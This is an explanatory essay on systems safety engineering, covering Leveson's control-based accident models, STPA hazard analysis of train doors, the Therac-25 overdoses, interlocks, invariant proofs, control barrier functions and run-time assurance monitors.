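|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Laws | Government reports, hearings, news of accidents |
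| Regulators and courts | Regulations, certification, penalties | Incident reports, whistleblowers' complaints |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, money and staff | Operations reports |
| Operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audits, requests for changes |
| Operators and automatic controllers | Commands to the machinery | Sensor readings |

A parallel hierarchy covers design and manufacture, and the two hierarchies need to exchange information. An aircraft manufacturer has to tell airlines what conditions it assumed in its safety analysis, and the airlines have to report how the aircraft performs.

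Leveson applied this explanation to public drinking water in Ontario, Canada, where *E. coli* bacteria had contaminated a small town's supply. Her analysis has two constraints for the whole system. The first is that water quality must not be compromised. The second concerns recovery before a loss, and requires public health measures to reduce people's exposure if water quality is compromised.

The water system also illustrates the problem of delay. Local staff can measure leftover chlorine quickly, which gives them a rough sign of contamination. Laboratory analysis of water samples is more accurate but takes longer, and people keep drinking the water in the meantime. Delays at the top of the hierarchy are worse, since a new standard can take years to write and may be out of date when it appears. Leveson says a common solution is to give more responsibility to the lower levels, which get information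 sooner.

Control in Leveson's sense does not have to be rigid, so managers may set an objective and leave their staff free to choose how to meet it. She would prefer companies to take responsibility for safety, because they control the design directly, with government stepping in if they are unwilling or unable.

She also distinguishes obeying a constraint from obeying a procedure. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring their instructions, and those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania contributed to the 1979 accident by following their training. By this standard, the emergency staff who used paper slips and runners when the drug cabinets froze did nothing unsafe as long as each patient got the right drug.

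### Feedback and process models

According to Leveson, anyone or anything that controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result and a model of the process. A thermostat's goal is a set temperature. It acts by switching on a heater and observes the result through a temperature sensor. Its model is little more than the current temperature, the set temperature and a rule connecting them. An air traffic controller's model is far more complicated and is held partly in the controller's head. Leveson calls both of these "process models".

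The accuracy of a process model depends on the feedback that updates it. At Three Mile Island, a control room indicator showed whether a valve was receiving power, not whether the valve had moved, so operators could read the indicator correctly and still be wrong about the state of the plant.

Poor feedback can also make skilled people look clumsy. Pilots at the University of Graz in Austria kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the pedals were the same as those in the certified aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator's software did not show this. Without that cue, the pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas say the best solution is to add the missing movement to the software, rather than buy stronger pedals or retrain the pilots.

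The capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 had a similar cause and killed 193 people. The assistant boatswain, whose job was to close the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. The first officer normally stayed on deck until the doors were closed, but had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. He assumed they were closed and sailed. Water flooded the open car deck, which had no dividers to contain it, and the ship rolled over.

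The captain's order to sail would have been safe if his process model had been right. A few years earlier, one of the *Herald*'s sister ships had made the crossing with its bow doors open. It was in a hazardous state throughout the voyage but avoided a loss because it was lucky with the conditions.

### The Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander, whose software cut the engines at 40 metres, fits this description closely. The safety constraint was that the spacecraft must not hit the surface with more than a certain force. The controller was the descent software, which received feedback from magnetic sensors on the legs. Spurious signals from these sensors changed the software's process model from "descending" to "landed", so it shut down the engines, which would have been correct if the spacecraft had been on the ground.

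A programmer could have fixed this fault by making the software ignore the sensors while the legs unfolded. That would protect another lander with the same legs, but not one whose designers had left out some other normal signal. Leveson therefore asks why the software had the wrong model. Somebody had told the software engineers that such signals would indicate a landing, so their own process model of the legs was wrong before they wrote the software.

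Leveson then moves up a level, to management. The accident report listed a poor transition from "oversight" to "insight" as one factor, meaning that managers had stopped directing work in detail and instead set objectives and monitored progress. Leveson does not object to this in principle, but thinks that managers who delegate need feedback on whether the people below them are meeting the safety objectives. In this case, nobody with a view of both the legs and the software noticed that they were incompatible.

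Leveson and Thomas give an example in which software designed to prevent an accident contributed to one. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, it touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still in the air and blocked reverse thrust, as it was designed to do in flight. The pilots expected reverse thrust to work as usual and increased engine power to stop faster. The aircraft accelerated forward and hit a highway embankment. Both the pilots' actions and the software's response were based on wrong information about the state of the aircraft.

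### How control erodes

Even a well-designed control structure can stop working as the system changes. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, describes how an organisation can move into a high-risk state without anyone deciding that it should. People make a series of small adaptations, each of which seems reasonable, until almost any slight error can cause a major loss.

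NASA's space shuttle programme is her group's main example. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, quote an account in which NASA needed frequent launches to justify its budget. The faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. Fears about money and the programme's survival gradually weakened important procedures, and contractors with divided loyalties replaced some NASA staff. Before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, managers issued employees a screensaver counting down to the launch that would effectively complete the International Space Station.

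Dulac and colleagues also report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any given time, each allowing it to fly with a potential problem not completely resolved. It had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup. The number of waivers is alarming, but demonstrating erosion would require figures showing that they became more numerous or more serious over time. Dulac and colleagues also admit that NASA could not have waited to understand everything before launching.

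Success can speed up the process. In Leveson's account, people who see no losses come to believe that the risk has fallen, although it has not changed. They become less careful or cut back precautions, which raises the real risk. The lack of accidents then makes them even more confident, until an accident happens.

A diagram of who controls whom cannot show such a cycle, because the cycle develops over time. Leveson's group therefore uses system dynamics, a kind of computer simulation in which quantities such as schedule pressure and safety effort raise or lower one another. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues applied it to the *Columbia* accident and to the independent technical authority that NASA created to improve safety. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* proposes common patterns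 for investigators to look for.

Woods reached much the same diagnosis from a resilience perspective. *How to Design a Safety Organization* points out that the *Columbia* investigators and an earlier inquiry into failed Mars missions found the same process. In both cases, managers under pressure to be "faster, better, cheaper" had poor feedback about shrinking safety margins and unintentionally accepted riskier and riskier decisions.

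The remedy in STAMP is to keep the constraints in force and let as much else as possible change. For instance, a ferry company could let its first officers leave the deck early, as long as the captain had another way to know that the doors were closed. Treating every adaptation as a violation would lose useful ones, but a company that never checks them may not discover the dangerous ones until a ship sinks.

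### Why did the controls not prevent the loss?

Investigators who explain an accident as a chain of events have to decide how far back to trace it. Leveson observes that they tend to stop at an event that is familiar, breaks a rule, has a known cure or is politically acceptable to blame. They often stop at an operator, because it is hard to trace causes back through a person. She argues that there is no objective basis for calling the chosen event the root cause.

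In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The official report's chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the no-fly zone, which makes the pilots seem partly responsible. An independent account revealed that the American commander had exempted helicopters from that rule because of a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders.

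An investigator using STAMP starts instead with the constraint that pilots must always be able to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and asks why the controls did not enforce it. One reason was that the fighters' newer, jam-resistant radios could not communicate with the helicopters' older ones. The fighter pilots could also use an older radio mode, which their commanders had told them to use with other friendly aircraft but not with these helicopters. This explanation gives the air force something it can fix.

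The same approach raises many more questions about the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and a cloud of toxic gas escaped. Maintenance workers had washed the pipes without inserting a metal disc that would have kept the water out. Leveson asks why none of the plant's other controls worked, whereas an investigator could stop at the missing disc. The other controls included refrigeration, gauges, a scrubber and a flare tower for escaping gas, alarms, safety audits and emergency procedures.

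Her group's method for such investigations is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory). Investigators using it ask why the unsafe actions of operators, managers and regulators seemed reasonable at the time. MIT's list of STAMP research includes a 2025 study of the Sikorsky S-92A helicopter by Clementino Veras Neto, Rodrigo Rose and John Thomas. The helicopter mainly serves the offshore industry, under official exemptions because regulators have not certified it for raised landing decks. The researchers analysed a hypothetical accident based on a real incident and found unsafe decisions by crews, operators, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had authorised the exemptions.

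Describing every accident as a loss of control has a logical weakness. STAMP allows only a few possibilities: a controller did not give a necessary command, gave it at the wrong time, gave an unsafe one, or gave a safe one that was not followed. Together these cover almost anything, so no accident could prove the model false. It is better to judge STAMP as a guide to what investigators should look for. Investigators also still have to choose where to stop, because someone can always ask about a further cause, such as why the legislature did not pass a better law.

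### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a way to ask these questions before an accident. Analysts can begin while a system is still only a concept, when changes are cheap. They work through four steps:

1. Define the losses, the hazards that could lead to them and the safety constraints.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe, and the situations in which they would be.
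4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one, and write requirements that prevent this.

In the third step, analysts look for four kinds of unsafe control action. A controller may fail to give a command needed for safety, or give one when doing so is unsafe. It may give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop a continuing action too soon or apply it for too long.

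In his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, which Leveson supervised, Thomas (2013) made this step more systematic. Earlier analysts had mostly relied on the four kinds as prompts. Thomas asks analysts to list the conditions that matter and check the command against every combination of them. He also replaces vague findings with precise ones that an engineer can design for, such as changing "the robotic arm must not capture the spacecraft too early" to "the arm must not capture the spacecraft while its thrusters are on."

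### A worked example: train doors

Thomas's simplest example is a controller for the doors of a train. It could be a person or a computer, since the analysis begins before anyone has decided. The loss to avoid is death or injury to passengers or staff, and Thomas names three hazards:

- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- The doors open while the train is moving or not in a station.
- People cannot get out in an emergency.

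Each constraint rules out a hazard. The doors must not close on anyone, must not open while the train is moving or away from a station, and must let people out in an emergency. The last two constraints conflict if an emergency happens between stations. Thomas decides that the doors should open in that case if the train has stopped.

The controller can send four commands to the door mechanism: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. It needs feedback on the doors and the doorway, and information from elsewhere about the train. Its process model must therefore include whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway. If the design leaves out any of these, the controller cannot tell some dangerous situations from safe ones.

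Four conditions with two values each make 16 combinations. Thomas examines what happens if the controller gives the "open" command and what happens if it does not, and he merges combinations where a condition makes no difference. The first row of the table below gives his results. The second row applies the same test to "close", which is treated as a continuing action.

| Command | Unsafe if not given | Unsafe if given | Unsafe timing or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
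|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The train is at a platform with someone in the doorway, or has stopped in an emergency | The train is moving, or has stopped away from a platform with no emergency | Too many seconds after the train stops in an emergency | None |
| Close | The train is about to leave with its doors open | Someone is in the doorway | Before people have finished getting on or off, or after the train has started | The doors stop while partly open, or keep pushing against a person |

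The fourth column is empty for "open" because Thomas analyses "stop opening" as a separate command. The column has its present form partly because his procedure uncovered cases of commands applied for too long that early versions of STPA had not covered.

The table also shows problems that the door controller cannot solve. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, passengers may be hurt whether the doors open or stay shut. Thomas suggests letting them escape into the next carriage and making the brakes stop the train to keep this situation as short as possible. Both measures are outside the door controller, and someone designing only the doors might never have proposed them.

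An example for the fourth step is the case in which the controller does not reopen the doors although they have trapped someone. The doors might close on the strap of a passenger's bag. The door sensor is designed to detect objects at least 30 millimetres thick (an invented figure), and the strap is much thinner, so the sensor reports a clear doorway. The controller's process model is therefore wrong, and the controller keeps the doors closed. The driver gets the signal to leave, and the train may drag the passenger along the platform even though every part has met its specification.

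The door system must therefore detect anything in the doorway that could hold a passenger or their belongings, and reopen the doors if it finds something while the train is at the platform. Engineers can test this with straps, sleeves and fingers. They also need a plan for when a train leaves with someone caught. In Thomas's analysis, the doors then stay shut to keep the person from falling out, and the system alerts a crew member.

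*Safety Analysis and Design Improvement for Semi-Automatic Train Operation* (Suzuki, 2025) applies STPA to plans for partly automated trains on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen high-speed line. In one scenario, a train departs while a passenger stands undetected between the train's doors and the platform's safety doors. As in the strap example, this can happen without any component failing.

### What STPA can miss

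Thomas also analysed a valve in a nuclear power plant that cuts off a steam generator from the turbine. Closing it can contain a leak, but also removes one of the ways to cool the reactor. He considers three places where the plant could leak and whether the backup cooling is adequate, which again makes 16 combinations. Closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous in seven of them, which are all the cases with a leak and inadequate backup cooling. The operator may still be able to choose the less harmful option, but only the designers can prevent the dilemma, by making sure that the backup cooling works.

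Such results depend on the analysts thinking of the right conditions. Thomas acknowledges this and says no method can avoid it. He also calls his procedure a "brute-force" approach that can take a long time when there are many conditions, although software can do part of the work. Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi (2025), who drew a control structure for semi-automated trains in Europe, add that an STPA analysis is only as good as the control structure behind it. For example, if the structure omits a cleaner who can lock a train door with a key, the analysts will not consider what happens when the cleaner does so.

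STPA also does not measure how likely an accident is. According to the summary in MIT's list, a 2016 study of automated parking by Thomas and Megan France found that highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent. That count does not measure how dangerous the designs were, because some unsafe actions are much rarer or less harmful than others. The study does suggest that automation creates new problems as well as removing old ones. A worked example cannot show whether STPA finds more real dangers than older methods.

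### A definition of resilience that includes prevention

Leveson wrote about resilience in the 2006 book that set out the new field. People often define resilience as continuing or recovering after a major mishap, but in *Engineering Resilience into Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues use a more general definition that includes preventing upsets. They define resilience as a system's ability "to prevent or adapt to changing conditions" in order to maintain control over one of its properties, in this case safety or risk.

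By this definition, resilience includes prevention. A sensor that keeps doors from closing on a passenger makes a train more resilient, and so does a crew that can free somebody who is caught. Hollnagel's later definition also covers prevention, but does not specify which operations a system must sustain. Leveson and her colleagues require people to name the property they want to maintain, so a chemical plant that leaks toxic gas is not resilient with respect to safety, however well it meets its production targets.

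The disadvantage is that the definition covers nearly everything that keeps a system safe. Woods would call the door sensor robust rather than resilient, because its designers understood the danger it guards against. The distinction is useful even if one prefers Leveson's wording. Suppose a platform fills with smoke as a train pulls in. None of the controller's four conditions concerns the air on the platform, so it may open the doors and let the smoke in. A driver who can see the smoke and override the controller could keep the doors shut and drive on.

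The designers can give the driver an override without predicting the smoke. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. But an override also lets a driver open the doors at the wrong moment, so the analysts have to check that command too.

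## Can a system be designed so that it cannot enter a hazardous state?

STPA gives designers a list of constraints, such as "the doors must not open while the train is moving". They must then decide how firmly to enforce each one. They could instruct the driver, program the door controller, or build the train so that its doors physically can't open while it is moving.

To design a system that cannot enter a hazardous state, engineers can remove whatever makes that state possible, or block every path to it and prove that none remains. Both methods work well on machines that people understand thoroughly, but they protect less well when the real machine differs from the engineers' description of it.

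### Removing the danger

The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for removing hazards in a lecture of the late 1970s called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, he was inspired by a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. The plant processed cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. Kletz explains in *Inherently Safer Plants* that many plants of this type held large amounts of hot liquid under pressure, above its normal boiling point, so any leak turned into vapour and spray. They held so much because the process was inefficient, and only a little of the liquid reacted on each pass while the rest had to go round again.

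Kletz calls a design inherently safer if it avoids a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. He lists four ways to do this:

- **Use less of the dangerous material.** A chemical company can replace a large reaction vessel with a long, thin tube. A leak can then be no faster than the narrow tube allows, and closing a valve stops it.
- **Use a safer material.** A waterworks can adjust the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. Nobody can overdose the water, because the excess gas does not dissolve.
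- **Use the material in a less dangerous form.** Alfred Nobel did this in 1867 when he made dynamite by soaking nitroglycerine into an inert solid.
- **Eliminate equipment or operations.** One plant had two valves on different floors, so two people had to coordinate to work them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

The toxic gas at Bhopal came from a chemical that the plant made and used in a later step. Storing it was convenient but not essential. Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* estimates that if the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, instead of about a hundred tons from a tank. The refrigeration, scrubber and flare tower would then have mattered much less. Many companies drastically cut their stocks of such chemicals after the disaster.

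Kletz also distinguishes inherent safety from active and passive protection. A water spray is active because someone or something has to turn it on. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew may remove it and not put it back. An inherently safe design would use a material that can't burn, so it wouldn't depend on a spray or insulation.

He accepts that inherently safer designs are "not a recipe for absolute and complete safety". Higee, a compact rotating machine for separating liquids, is one of his favourite inventions. It holds a much smaller amount of dangerous liquid than a normal distillation column but has more moving parts. Companies were slow to buy it. Higee could halve the cost of distillation equipment, but that equipment was only a small part of the cost of a plant, and project managers did not want to risk a delay for a small saving.

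Designers cannot remove a hazard that the system needs to do its job. A radiotherapy machine, for example, must produce radiation to treat a tumour.

### Interlocks

Designers can keep a hazard away from the conditions that make it harmful. An interlock does this by preventing two states from occurring together. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors can't open while it is moving and which can't move while its doors are open.

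Railways have used interlocks since the nineteenth century. In a traditional signal box, the signaller pulls levers to set the signals and the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. Metal bars link the levers, so pulling the lever for one route locks the levers for every route that conflicts with it. The signaller therefore can't give two trains permission to use the same crossing at the same time. But the bars can't stop a train, so a driver who passes a red signal can still cause a collision.

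A computer can do the same job by checking that one condition holds before it allows another, and in the 1980s one manufacturer relied too heavily on this.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records.

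The machine could treat shallow tumours with a beam of electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger, because the beam first had to pass through a target and a filter that absorbed much of its energy. The filter sat on a turntable, along with the magnets that spread the weaker electron beam to a safe concentration. The hazardous state was a strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

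AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent hazardous states. For the Therac-25, AECL moved many of these checks into software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently ignored programming errors. It put the probability of "Computer selects wrong mode" at four in a billion, without justification.

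In March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up to correct the letter, then quickly pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its bending magnets, and because of a programming error, the software checked for corrections only while it was setting the first one. Her correction reached the part of the program that positioned the turntable but not the part that set the beam, so the turntable moved to the electron position with the beam still set for X-rays.

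The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered far too little radiation. She was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to proceed as the patient was getting up to find help. He should have received 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations indicated that he had actually received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered to about a square centimetre of his back in less than a second. He died five months later, and a second patient at the same hospital died after the same error occurred in April.

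The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew on his Therac-20 whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he found that the students were triggering the error by correcting their entries in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. The same error had killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked these circuits. The two machines differed in other ways, but the effect of an interlock is rarely this clear.

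AECL at first tried to fix individual faults. After a 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, it blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position, although its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed that safety had improved by at least "five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. A consultant to the hospital recommended an independent position sensor, which AECL did not install. In January 1987, a different software error caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington.

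The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable to keep the machine out of the hazardous state. AECL also added a circuit to limit the harm if the machine entered that state, by shutting off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. An FDA official later wrote that nobody could be certain of having found every dangerous software problem, but expressed confidence that the new safety features would prevent catastrophes. This confidence is better founded than AECL's earlier claim because it does not depend on having found every error.

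Hardware interlocks can break too, but Leveson and Turner point out that hardware usually has fewer ways to fail, so its failures are easier to protect against. They advise companies not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Many companies ignored this advice. Leveson's follow-up article, *The Therac-25* (2017), reports that software often still replaces such hardware in aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants.

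### What it means for a state to be unreachable

An interlock works only if it blocks every path to the hazardous state. Engineers can check this by modeling the machine as a set of states with permitted steps between them.

Take a much simplified radiation machine. Its turntable has two positions, electron and X-ray, and its beam has three settings: off, weak and strong. That gives six combinations, and the hazardous one is a strong beam with the turntable in the electron position. The machine starts in the electron position with the beam off, and it follows two rules:

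- The turntable moves only while the beam is off.
- The strong beam comes on only while the turntable is in the X-ray position.

An engineer can start from the initial state, list every state that one permitted step leads to, and repeat this for each new state until no more appear. The finished list has five states, all except the hazardous one, which is therefore unreachable. Without the rule about moving the turntable, an operator could easily reach the hazardous state by turning on the strong beam in the X-ray position and then rotating the turntable.

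The general definition needs only a few symbols. Let *S* be the set of starting states and *H* the set of hazardous ones. Let *R* be every state that the system can reach from *S* in any number of steps, whatever permitted actions its controller takes and whatever disturbances occur. A disturbance is anything that affects the system but that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. The hazardous states are unreachable if *R* and *H* have no state in common:

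*R* ∩ *H* = ∅

Listing states is practical for six of them but not for a program with billions. Engineers can instead look for an invariant, a set of states *I* that the system can never leave. The proof has three parts:

1. *I* contains every starting state.
2. Every permitted step from a state in *I*, under every permitted disturbance, leads to another state in *I*.
3. *I* contains no hazardous state.

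For the simplified machine, *I* can be the set of all states where this sentence is true: "If the strong beam is on, the turntable is in the X-ray position." It is true in the starting state because the beam is off. It stays true when the strong beam is turned on, since the second rule allows this only when the turntable is in the X-ray position. It stays true when the turntable moves, since the first rule requires the beam to be off. Turning the beam down or off can't make it false either. The sentence is false in the hazardous state, so the machine never gets there.

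The engineer has now covered every possible sequence of steps, however long, by checking each type of step once, whereas a test covers only the sequences that somebody tries. AECL told users that it had tested the Therac-25's software for 2,700 hours, then clarified that it meant 2,700 hours of use. Few operators in that time would have made the specific correction needed to trigger the fault within the few seconds when it could occur.

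### Stopping in time

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car travelling towards a wall at 100 miles per hour and only two feet away from it. The car has not hit the wall, but no driver or computer can prevent the collision. Designers therefore have to keep the car out of every state from which a collision is unavoidable.

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its controller takes 0.5 seconds to react, and its brakes then slow it by 5 metres per second every second, or 5 m/s². The distance it needs is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking. With speed *v*, delay *t* and braking *a*, that is:

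*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = (20 × 0.5) + (20² ÷ 10) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

If the controller always reacts with at least 50 metres to spare, a collision is unreachable.

Now suppose that the road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s². The vehicle needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. If the controller reacts at 50 metres as before, the vehicle uses 10 of them during the delay and has 40 left for braking. Its speed at the obstacle is:

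√(20² − 2 × 4 × 40) = √80 ≈ 9 metres per second

That is about 32 km/h, so braking that is one-fifth weaker than expected leaves the vehicle with nearly half its original speed at impact. The first calculation was correct for a vehicle with better brakes. A state is always "unreachable" according to some model, and anyone who relies on the word needs to know the model's assumptions.

### Barrier functions

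The 50-metre figure applies at one speed, but a controller needs a rule that works at any speed and distance. Engineers can provide one with a control barrier function, usually written *h*(*x*), which assigns each state *x* a number that is zero or more if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. The controller must then keep this number from falling below zero.

For the vehicle, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop. It is the safety margin in metres. In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo worked out the condition for a system to stay inside such a set: whenever *h* is zero, it must not be decreasing. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a more practical version that applies throughout the safe set and not just at its edge. In every state, some permitted command *u* must satisfy:

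rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Here α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it approaches zero.

If we ignore the reaction delay, the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. In this example, the rule allows the margin to shrink each second by no more than half its current size. At a steady 20 m/s, the margin shrinks by 20 metres per second. Full braking at 5 m/s² stops it from shrinking, and half braking halves the rate.

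| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Fastest permitted loss of margin | What the vehicle may do at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 30 m/s | Speed up by at most 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 20 m/s | Hold its speed, but not speed up |
| 60 m | 20 m | 10 m/s | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

The rule can work as a filter on commands from a human driver or a complicated computer program. At 100 metres, a command to hold speed passes through unchanged. At 60 metres, the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the rule, which is to brake at 2.5 m/s².

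A filter like this protects people only while it is running. *On the Degree of Safety*, a paper from September 2026, distinguishes whether any controller could keep a system in the safe set from whether a particular controller does. Sixty metres from the obstacle, the vehicle could still stop, but it won't if the driver is asleep and nothing intervenes.

The condition also helps the system recover. If a modelling error or a sensor fault lets *h* fall below zero, the same inequality requires *h* to increase, so the controller steers the system back towards the safe set. This works only if the controls are strong enough. At 30 metres, the vehicle's margin is −10 metres, and the rule would require braking at 6.25 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. Engineers can leave room for recovery by setting the boundary farther out. If they plan for braking of only 4 m/s² when the brakes can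 deliver 5, the boundary moves out to 50 metres. A vehicle 45 metres away can then still satisfy the rule by braking at 4.5 m/s².

### Run-time assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

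The system is an example of run-time assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues explain in their tutorial. A primary controller, which may be a pilot or a complex computer program, runs the machine. A monitor watches the machine and, if danger is close, transfers control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. In the Simplex architecture, a common version, the monitor switches between the two controllers.

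Before each command runs, the monitor can calculate whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety if it took over afterward. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. This is an invariant proof carried out while the machine is running. The invariant, that the backup can still bring the machine to safety, holds at the start, and the monitor blocks any command that would break it.

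With run-time assurance, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. They can replace the primary controller without repeating that work, even with a neural network too complex to verify. This also attracts people who want verified limits on AI systems. But run-time assurance adds cost and more parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller could do the job alone.

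The backup must also bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain. A car can stop at the side of the road, an aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The backup's abilities limit what the primary controller is allowed to do. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to loosen this limit by giving a mobile robot several verified backups and choosing among them as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

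The F-16 system's designers ranked "prevent collisions" third among their requirements, below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". During development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary climb would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them unprotected. The designers studied when pilots would pull up themselves, and set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. In practice, this meant acting less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a collision.

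The designers also let pilots turn the system off, and it does not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is flying too slowly to complete the manoeuvre. A crash is therefore still possible. The designers gave up a complete guarantee so that pilots would use the system, and it worked in the student's case.

### When the model is wrong

Engineers can protect a proof against some errors by assuming a range of values instead of one. If they assume that the vehicle brakes at anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s² and make the controller react at 60 metres, the proof covers both dry and wet roads. A method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends this idea to disturbances that change from moment to moment. Park and Tu (2026) explain in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that it finds all the states from which the worst possible disturbance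 would force the system into failure, whatever the controller did. The calculation treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game who always makes the most damaging move. The guarantee still depends on the limits engineers set for the disturbance. If they assume braking of at least 4 m/s² and the road is icy, the vehicle may crash.

Sensor errors cause a related problem. Suppose the vehicle is 45 metres from the obstacle when its sensor reads 50. With perfect brakes and the usual half-second delay, it has 35 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, point out that standard reachability calculations assume that the controller has the system's exact state. A controller that uses an estimate may intervene too late to keep the system out of a hazardous state.

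They propose that the calculation include the uncertainty, so that the controller keeps further away when its estimate is poor. In simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when a standard filter treated estimates as exact. But their guarantee is weaker than an ordinary proof, because it gives a minimum probability of safety at each moment, not for a whole journey. If the errors at different moments were independent, a 99% chance of safety at each of 100 moments would give only about a 37% chance of staying safe throughout. Real errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, which would usually improve the odds, but the guarantee does not establish by how much.

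### Hazards that nobody listed

The simplified radiation machine leaves out the third position of the Therac-25's turntable, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would fall. No beam should be on in that position, because nothing there would spread it or measure it.

Suppose an engineer adds this position to the simplified machine but changes nothing else. The two rules still keep the strong beam off unless the turntable is in the X-ray position, and the proof is still correct. But neither rule stops the weak beam from coming on in the third position, where it would be narrow enough to injure a patient. The proof doesn't cover this state because the engineer never listed it as hazardous.

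Mistakes of this type may be more important than errors in code. According to Leveson's follow-up article, almost all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, and the Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors. Proving that software meets its requirements won't reveal a missing requirement. Leveson would prefer engineers to spend less effort showing that software meets its specification and more working out what the specification should contain. She gives no count of accidents to support "almost all", but the Mars Polar Lander and the Moscow airliner both fit her description.

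A good safety record is little help here because, as Leveson notes, it covers only the conditions people have already met. New technology makes this worse because there is less time to find out what could go wrong before it is sold. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson writes that a discovery once took about 30 years to become a commercial product, but only two or three by 2011.

### State spaces too large to check

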